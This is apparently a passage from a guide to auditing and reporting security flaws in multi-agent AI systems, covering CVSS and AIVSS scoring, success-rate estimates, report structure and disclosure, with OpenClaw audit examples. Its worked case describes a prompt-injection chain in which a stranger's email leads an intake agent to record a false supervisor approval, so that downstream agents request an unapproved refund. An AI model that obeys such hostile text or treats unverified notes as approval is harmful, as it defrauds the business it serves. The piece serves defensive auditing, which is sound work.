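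The formula from NVD multiplies the base score by a weight for each of these metrics and for Remediation Level, which describes whether a fix exists. It then rounds up. Unproven has a weight of 0.91 and Reasonable has 0.96. If the auditor leaves Remediation Level unset, its weight is 1:

8.6 × 0.91 × 1 × 0.96 = 7.51, which rounds up to **7.6**

Other combinations change the result only slightly:

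| Exploit maturity | Report confidence | Refund desk's score |
|---|---|---|
| Not set | Not set | 8.6 |
| Proof-of-Concept (0.94) | Reasonable (0.96) | 7.8 |
| Unproven (0.91) | Reasonable (0.96) | 7.6 |
| Unproven (0.91) | Unknown (0.92) | 7.2 |

The finding is still rated High even in the last row, where the auditor is unsure what is happening. That is reasonable for a measure of severity, but the adjusted score communicates doubt poorly. A reader who sees only 7.6 can't tell whether the flaw is well confirmed or more serious but backed by weaker evidence.

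Version 4.0 has no Report Confidence metric. FIRST notes that the metric was usually set to Confirmed, so it rarely distinguished one finding from another. FIRST lets other groups add their own metrics as an extension with a separate vector, so auditors could define a confidence metric, but for a single report it is simpler to state the confidence in a line of plain text.

Version 4.0 keeps exploit maturity and gives it more influence. The refund desk's base score of 8.7 falls to 7.7 if a proof of concept is public, and to 6.6 (Medium) if there is no public exploit and no known attack.

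Under *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*, the test is whether proof-of-concept code or instructions are publicly available. This suits a product with thousands of users, since publication helps attackers everywhere, but not the refund desk, because nobody is likely to publish an exploit for one shop's private system. Every flaw in such a system would get the lower score until someone attacked it. The auditor should report the base score and state separately that no attack is known.

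### When does a description become a proof of concept?

The threat multiplier in OWASP's AIVSS raises a related problem. In the cascading-failure example, which starts from a CVSS score of 7.1, the final score is 9.4 with a proof of concept. Without one, the multiplier falls from 0.97 to 0.50:

7.1 + (10 − 7.1) × 0.8 × 0.50 = 8.26, which rounds to **8.3**

The finding drops from Critical to High. But OWASP counts either working exploit code or a "detailed walkthrough" as a proof of concept, and a good audit report contains one. An auditor could therefore move the finding from High to Critical just by writing up the chain in detail.

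OWASP sets the bar low because AI systems can increasingly turn a description of a flaw into a working attack. On this view, a clear description makes an attack more likely, at least if attackers can read it. But AIVSS, unlike CVSS 4.0, does not require the walkthrough to be public, and outsiders can't use a confidential report to the shop.

The wording is also unclear about whether anyone must have shown that the steps work. OWASP reserves 0.50 for flaws that are only "theoretical". A reasonable reading is that a walkthrough counts as a proof of concept if its attack steps have worked at least on a copy, and that a chain with an assumed link is still theoretical. The refund desk's messages have worked on a copy, so its multiplier would be 0.97.

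The choice of multiplier makes little difference for the refund desk, because a flaw that starts at 8.7 has little room to rise. Its AIVSS score is 9.5 with a multiplier of 0.97 and 9.1 with 0.50, so it is Critical either way. When the choice changes the band, as in the 7.1 example, the auditor should give both scores and explain the difference.

### Combining the links' success rates

The success rates of the first three links, measured on the copy, give an estimated chance that one attempt gets through all three:

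0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = **0.18**, or 18 per cent

Multiplying the rates is valid here because the auditor measured each one after the previous link had succeeded. The 50 per cent applies to an intake agent that has already obeyed the email, and the 40 per cent applies to an orchestrator that already has the false note in its memory. The calculation is P(email works) × P(note, given email) × P(request, given email and note).

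Multiplying rates from unrelated tests can give a result far from the true combined rate. Suppose two agents run on the same model, and each obeys half of the hostile wordings that an auditor tries. Multiplying the two rates gives 25 per cent, but the true rate is 50 per cent if the same wordings fool both agents, and zero if no wording fools both. If the refund desk's three rates had come from unrelated tests, the true combined rate could lie anywhere from zero to 40 per cent.

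The estimate can also be too high if the auditor tests the orchestrator with notes that are much more convincing than those the intake agent writes. For example, the orchestrator might obey a polished note from the auditor 90 per cent of the time, and the calculation would then give about 41 per cent.

A smaller version of this problem affects the 18 per cent estimate. All 20 runs of the orchestrator probe started from the same false note, and the other nine might have worked better or worse. Spreading the runs across all ten notes would have made the estimate more reliable.

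The samples are also small. Adding up the uncertainty in the logarithms of the three rates gives an approximate 95 per cent interval of about 9 to 37 per cent, which the report should include with the estimate. It should also explain that the rate covers only the first three links, so the rate for completed refunds can't be higher and may be lower.

The 18 per cent estimates how often the attack would reach the payments agent, so it is also not a measure of confidence. Even a low rate could be well established. The doubt about the payment company would remain even if the first three links succeeded every time.

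### A model finding

The complete finding for the refund chain could look like this. It splits the original last link in two because the evidence is better for the agent's request than for the payment.

Finding 1: A stranger's email may lead to an unapproved refund

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Severity | High. CVSS-B 8.7, version 4.0, treating the four agents and the payment service as one system |
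| Vector | Ease of attack: AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N. Impact: VC:N/VI:H/VA:N/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N |
| Confidence | Inferred. The auditor observed links 1 to 4 separately on a copy, but no test has covered link 5 or the whole chain in one run |
| Categories | CWE-441 (confused deputy); OWASP ASI01, ASI06 and ASI07 |
| Cause | The orchestrator accepts a note in the shared memory as proof of a supervisor's approval, and text from a customer can lead the intake agent to write such a note |
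| Exploit scenario | A thief buys something, keeps it and emails the refund desk. The messages lead the intake agent to record that a supervisor has approved a refund. The orchestrator believes the note, and the payments agent refunds the order |
| Possible loss | Up to $500 for each refund. A thief might repeat the attack, but the auditor did not test repeated refunds |
| Known attacks | None. The auditor holds test messages that work on the copy and has not published them |
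| Immediate fix | A clerk checks the supervisors' system before approving any refund |
| Lasting fix | The payment software rejects every refund without a matching approval in the supervisors' system, and no agent can write to that system. The memory software labels each note with its original source |
| Retest | On the copy, send the payment software a made-up refund request with no approval and confirm that it refuses. Then repeat the probes for links 1 to 3, with 20 runs each |

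| Link | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An email steers the intake agent | 18 of 20 runs | Demonstrated on a copy |
| 2. The intake agent records a false approval | 10 of 20 runs, each after link 1 had succeeded | Demonstrated on a copy |
| 3. The orchestrator asks for a refund | 8 of 20 runs with a false note, and none without it | Demonstrated on a copy |
| 4. The payments agent requests the refund | 1 of 1 run, for $40 | Demonstrated with a stub |
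| 5. The payment company pays | Not run. The agent's credential allows refunds of up to $500, and no setting requires an approval | Inferred from permissions |

Estimated success rate for links 1 to 3 together: 18 per cent per attempt (95 per cent interval about 9 to 37).

The title uses "may" because "leads to" would present an inference as a fact. If the complete chain had worked on a copy, the auditor could use "can", as long as the title also mentioned the copy.

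The fixes don't depend on the missing evidence. Even if the payment company rejected unapproved refunds, the shop would be relying on a check it hadn't known about, and the false notes could still affect other decisions.

### Whether to run the last step on a copy

The auditor could improve this evidence without moving money. Many payment companies offer a test mode that processes requests as usual but makes no real payments. With the company's permission, the auditor could connect the copied desk to it and see whether a refund request with no approval goes through. If it did, link 5 would change from "inferred" to "demonstrated on a copy".

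The auditor should also send some emails through the whole copied desk, because no single run has yet covered every link. If 18 per cent of attempts reach the payments agent, 16 runs give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one succeed. At 9 per cent, the low end of the range, the same chance takes 32 runs. At a true rate of 18 per cent, 20 attempts would all fail only about 2 per cent of the time, so 20 failures in a row would suggest that the full chain succeeds less often than the separate tests implied.

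There are reasons not to run the full chain on a test copy. A payment company's test mode may skip the fraud checks that apply to real refunds, so a success there would not prove that a real refund would go through. The live desk may also differ from the copy. A complete working attack is more dangerous to store than a set of separate probes, because anyone who stole it could use it immediately. And if the shop has already agreed to add the approval check, another demonstration won't change what it does.

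The test is still worth running for the refund desk because the copy already exists, the extra work is small, and the test could reveal a control that the auditor missed. It would not be worth running if the auditor had to build a copy from scratch and that cost more than the repair. In either case, the shop should have a clerk approve refunds while it waits for the result.

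## What goes into the audit report, and who receives it?

The example finding for the refund chain would fill about a page of the audit report. The rest of the report covers what the auditor tested, on which version of the system, and what still needs cleaning up. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard divides a report into a short summary for managers and a technical part for the engineers who make the repairs. That division works for agents too, but the technical part needs more detail than usual because an agent's behaviour can change with its model, prompts or memory.

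### The parts of the report

| Part | Usual contents | What agents add |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | The worst findings and what to do first | Any agent the owner should switch off or restrict at once |
| Scope and dates | Systems tested, test period, who gave permission | Every agent, tool, shared memory and test account |
| Versions | Software releases and settings | Exact model version, prompts, tool descriptions, guardrails, and the memory at the start |
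| Methods | Techniques and tools | Number of runs, control runs, each probe's oracle, and any model used as attacker or judge |
| Not tested | Excluded systems and techniques | Links that nobody ran, and differences between the copy and the live system |
| Findings | Weaknesses, most severe first | Whole chains, with a status for each link |
| Fixes | Immediate and lasting repairs | Whether a fix depends on a model's judgement |
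| Retest | What the auditor repeated, and when | Success rates before and after the fix |
| Marks | Files and accounts created and removed | Memory notes, summaries, scheduled tasks, and prompts the model supplier keeps |
| Traces | Extracts from logs | Complete traces of the runs, in a separate restricted file |

Suppliers often use one general name for successive releases of a model, so the auditor should record the exact version tested. The settings matter just as much. In *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, a post by OpenClaw, the project's founder, Peter Steinberger, objects that *Agents of Chaos* tested agents with guardrails disabled, broad shell access and no sandbox. He writes that the paper has since added a short acknowledgment about the guardrails, but the headlines never did. The failures did happen, but an owner who uses a sandbox can't tell from a headline whether they apply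 to their own system. For the same reason, wherever the report gives the refund desk result of "18 of 20 runs", it should also give the model version and state that the desk was a copy.

The list of untested parts should give a reason for each gap. In the refund desk audit, the rules of engagement forbade a real payment, and the auditor ran out of time to test email attachments. The shop could close the first gap by getting the payment company's permission and the second by paying for another day of testing. Without the list, a reader might assume the auditor had tested attachments and found nothing wrong.

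Within the findings, the complete refund chain should come before its separate weaknesses, which look modest on their own.

The auditor should word the retest result carefully when a fix relies on a model. If the shop rewrites the orchestrator's instructions and unapproved refund requests fall from 8 of 20 runs to 2 of 20, the change has probably helped, because chance alone would produce a drop that large only about 3 per cent of the time. But strangers can still get a request through, so the report should call the weakness "reduced" and leave the finding open. If instead the payment software now refuses unapproved refunds, and no agent can create an approval, the auditor can mark the finding "fixed" after far fewer tests.

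The record of marks for the refund desk might look like this:

| Mark | Where it was | Removed? |
|---|---|---|
| 18 random codes | Reference fields in the copy's case database | Yes. The auditor restored the snapshot, and a search found none |
| 10 false approval notes | The copy's shared memory | Yes, in the same way |
| One request for $40 | The stub's log | Kept as evidence until the retest |
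| Test prompts | The model supplier's logs | No. The supplier deletes them after 30 days |

The last row tells the shop that someone else still holds working attack text, and for how long.

### Enough evidence, but no ready-made attack

The shop's engineers need the starting state, the exact messages, the number of runs and the effect that counts as success, so that they can reproduce the failure and later confirm that it has stopped.

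The exact wording of a working prompt injection is dangerous to circulate, because anyone can paste it into an email. The auditor should therefore keep it in a restricted annex. The main report can explain that a customer's email led the intake agent to record a false approval, though even that may be too much to share outside the shop until the fix is in place.

A September 2026 record for a flaw in ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace for add-ons called skills, is a good model of careful evidence. Readers can see what the maintainers proved and what they did not, without being given an attack on the real service. ClawHub fetches a profile picture from any web address a user supplies, so an attacker could supply one that leads to an internal service. The maintainers tested this on their own computer by making the software connect to a listener they controlled. According to the record, which stack.watch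 reproduces as CVE-2026-100601, they did not demonstrate access to internal production services, disclosure of credentials or execution of code.

Traces are harder to share because they can contain customers' details and passwords. ClawHub's *Audit OpenClaw Security*, a page about a tool that collects diagnostics, advises users not to give the tool raw secrets and to review or redact its output before sharing it. Blacking out every name in a trace can hide the movement of data that the trace is meant to prove. Replacing each real value with a consistent label, such as CUSTOMER-1, is better because readers can still follow one person's data from agent to agent.

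If the auditor finds a working password, they should tell the owner that day, and the owner should change it. The report can identify the password by its location and last few characters.

### The OpenClaw audit of September 2026

OpenClaw began as Steinberger's weekend project in November 2025. By late August 2026, about 388,000 people had starred it on GitHub, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. Trail of Bits audited it through Patch the Planet, an OpenAI initiative that helps open-source projects find and fix flaws, and OpenClaw published an account of the results.

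ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of that account, reports that Trail of Bits confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, which the project handled in 27 private advisories. Of the vulnerabilities, 2 were High severity, 16 Medium and 6 Low, and none was Critical. The auditors used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to help look for flaws, and human experts then reviewed the results.

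Most of the recurring faults concerned permissions. Similar faults in OpenClaw and ClawHub became public on September 26, though it's unclear whether the audit found any of them.

Permissions did not always carry over from one step of an agent's request to the next. For example, OpenClaw can require approval before an agent runs a program on a connected computer, but a command for Google Meet calls let an agent run one without approval (CVE-2026-100599).

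The software also used several internal names for the same thing and did not always treat them alike. The refund desk would have this problem if the intake agent blocked a dishonest customer by email address while the payments agent identified the same person only by account number.

In other cases, OpenClaw checked one thing and then acted on another. In CVE-2026-100597, it checked that a file was inside the permitted area, but an attacker who changed the file's path at the right moment could make OpenClaw delete or rename something outside that area. In CVE-2026-100598, when someone reacted to an ordinary message in the chat app Signal, OpenClaw could take the reaction as approval of a different, pending action.

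The audit's lesson was that a long-running agent's permissions have to be checked again during the task, so that withdrawing one takes effect at once. In CVE-2026-100604, the person who first published an organisation's skill on ClawHub could still transfer or delete it after losing their privileges there. An auditor could test for this on the copy of the refund desk by starting a refund, withdrawing the payments agent's permission halfway through, and checking whether the stub still receives a request.

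According to ClawBeat, OpenClaw fixed all the "actionable" issues and released the fixes in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33. The second is a long-term support release, for users who want security fixes with few other changes. "Actionable" may exclude findings that the project decided not to address. A client's report should list any such findings and explain why they were left unchanged.

These faults are in ordinary code, so engineers can fix them and write tests that give the same result every time. Both are much harder with a model's tendency to follow hostile instructions. The absence of Critical findings is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a particular installation is safe, because each owner chooses the agents' tools and permissions.

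The audit was also not fully independent, because the auditor had links to the project's backers. OpenAI runs Patch the Planet with Trail of Bits, supports OpenClaw, and has Steinberger leading one of its teams. These connections are no reason to reject the results, but an audit report should disclose them.

### Whom to tell

The shop commissioned the refund desk's audit, so it receives the whole report. Other companies need only the part they can fix:

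| Where the flaw lies | Example | Who can fix it | CVE identifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The model obeys hostile text in many different products | The model's developer | Unlikely for a general tendency |
| Framework | The software skips an approval step | The framework's maintainers | Usually |
| Tool | A payment plug-in ignores its refund limit | The tool's supplier | Usually, if others use the tool |
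| Deployment | The shop's orchestrator trusts unlabelled notes | The shop | No |

An auditor who works under a confidentiality agreement can't simply write to a supplier. The rules of engagement should settle in advance whether the auditor or the shop contacts the supplier, and how long they will wait before telling anyone else.

Usually a researcher reports the flaw privately, the vendor prepares a fix, and the CVE record becomes public with the fix or soon afterwards. University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* describes a case in which researchers at DepthFirst found that a malicious web page could steal an OpenClaw user's access token and run commands on their computer. OpenClaw released a patch in late January 2026, and the flaw became public on February 3.

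GCVE's *CVE-2026-41333* (2026) is a short CVE record that lists the affected OpenClaw versions and describes a flaw that let attackers get around a limit on password guesses. It includes CISA's answers to three SSVC questions: there was no known exploitation, an attacker couldn't automate the attack, and the technical impact was partial. An owner can use the record to decide how quickly to update without learning exactly how to carry out the attack.

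Vendors don't all treat prompt injection as a vulnerability. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVE identifier because hidden prompts could leak a customer's data. OpenClaw's maintainers ask whether a report shows a real boundary violation or intended behavior. Steinberger explains that OpenClaw is built for one trusted person per agent, so anyone else who can use the agent shares its access to tools. Under that policy, the maintainers would probably reject a report that a stranger in a group chat got an agent to run a command, but they would have a much harder time rejecting one in which the stranger's message got past an approval step.

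A report of prompt injection should therefore state which promise the attack broke. If the maintainers of the refund desk's framework say it labels every memory entry with its source, but it drops the label, they need to fix it. If the framework never offered labels, the shop has to add them or choose other software.

### When many products share the flaw

A flaw in widely used software needs more preparation, because attackers may learn of it before most users can install the fix. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes a process that OpenAI proposed after two serious flaws came to light in PHP, a language that runs many websites. Calif, a security company, had found one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol, and another company, Wiz, had independently found both. The process has five stages:

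1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw, build a fix, and use AI models to look for ways around it.
2. Affected organisations, such as hosting companies, get early notice so that they can prepare defences.
3. The responders bring in government agencies.
4. Once the fix and the timetable settle, maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
5. After the release, the responders publish guidance and help operators install the fix.

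Maintainers decide who learns about a flaw before the public does. They consider whether an organisation protects others, how long it needs and whether it can keep a secret. Each participant gets only what its job requires, such as a working exploit or signs of an attack to look for in network logs. The timetable changes if attackers start using the flaw, if details leak or if a public patch reveals it. OpenAI is still asking how long the private period should last and how to weigh the benefits of telling many organisations early against the risk of a leak.

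A flaw found in an audit can easily go unfixed. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that a security audit found one of the PHP flaws in 2024. According to the PHP Foundation, the developers disagreed about which fix would do least harm, few of them knew that part of the code well, and they knew of no way to use the flaw to run code remotely. Work on a fix stalled and restarted for months. PHP released its fix on October 21, 2026, and companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day.

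The refund shop could make a similar mistake by waiting for proof that the payment company would pay. The report should name a person responsible for each fix and give its due date.

### Machine-written reports

AI has made plausible security reports very easy to write. In January 2026, the file-transfer project curl ended its bug bounty after receiving many reports that sounded technical but contained nothing exploitable. OpenClaw received 1,309 reports between January 10 and April 30, about 12 a day. It published 535 and closed 746 as invalid.

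OpenClaw rejected as invalid 95 of the 109 reports that claimed Critical severity, or 87 per cent, compared with about 54 per cent of the others. Some of the rejected reports described intended features, such as plug-ins running code. The project was judging complaints about its own software, so a judge who was stricter with the project might have accepted more of them. But OpenClaw publishes its rules in a file called SECURITY.md, so researchers can at least check its reasoning.

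Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) identifies three jobs for a maintainer who receives these reports in large numbers: removing duplicates, rejecting false alarms and correcting severity. Software can compare new reports with old ones fairly well. The other two jobs are harder, partly because models rate everything as critical without guidance. Documents explaining what a project does and doesn't protect reduced false alarms considerably. One maintainer quoted in Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* found that other AI-written reports were typically right that a bug existed but "almost always wrong about the security model of our project".

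OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a process in which engineers at Trail of Bits review the model's findings before reporting them to maintainers. The engineers reproduce the evidence for each issue, compare it with the project's documentation, remove duplicates and reassess the severity. They also write patches, and the maintainers decide which to accept and how to handle disclosure. In the first week, Trail of Bits submitted 64 proposed code changes to 19 projects, which had already accepted 37 of them.

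Even correct findings can arrive faster than a small team can fix them. Trail of Bits has so far counted 2,055 reported issues across 72 codebases. Projects have accepted patches for 472 of them, or 23 per cent, while 67 per cent still have no patch. An auditor should therefore agree with the owner on which flaws to fix first.

GitHub's Security Lab, which looks for flaws in open-source software, also has people check its agents' findings. In *How to scan for vulnerabilities with GitHub Security Lab's AI-powered framework*, Mo and Stöckli (2026) say they had reported more than 80 vulnerabilities with this method by March. In an interview in *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (Zorz, 2026), Stöckli says a researcher validates every report and includes a working demonstration. The researcher usually sends it from a personal account, answers questions and helps to test the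 fix. Stöckli believes this contributes to the team's 95 per cent fix rate. The team also chooses which flaws to report, so the rate doesn't show how much the personal contact helps.

Cloudflare, an internet security company, has automated more of the checking. Its *security-audit-skill* is a set of instructions that turns a coding agent into an auditor. Cloudflare says that in the first version, three agents mapped the software, others each tried one class of attack, and another group tried to disprove the results. The skill wrote the surviving findings as a report for people and as a file called findings.json, in which every finding has the same fields. Ordinary code checked the file's format, and then a fresh agent compared each finding with the source code.

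A file like this lets the owner import findings into a repair list, spot duplicates and schedule retests without copying anything by hand. But a correctly formatted finding can still be wrong, and the fresh agent may overlook the same things as the first if both use the same model. The skill also appears to miss many issues in a single run. Claude Marketplaces, a directory of such tools, mentions tests in which one run caught only about half the issues, but it gives no details of the tests.

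For a small audit, the most useful part of Cloudflare's skill may be its rule that a suspected flaw isn't confirmed unless it has a concrete victim, resource or security outcome. The refund chain has all three: the shop, its payment account and an unapproved refund. The auditor could apply this rule to every AI-generated finding, then have a named person repeat the test before the finding goes into the report.

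Not all companies have followed curl in cutting rewards. OpenAI announced in November that it would pay researchers more (Hale, 2026, *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient*). Higher rewards may attract skilled researchers, but they also give people a stronger reason to submit weak machine-written reports, so a company that raises them will probably need more staff to check submissions.
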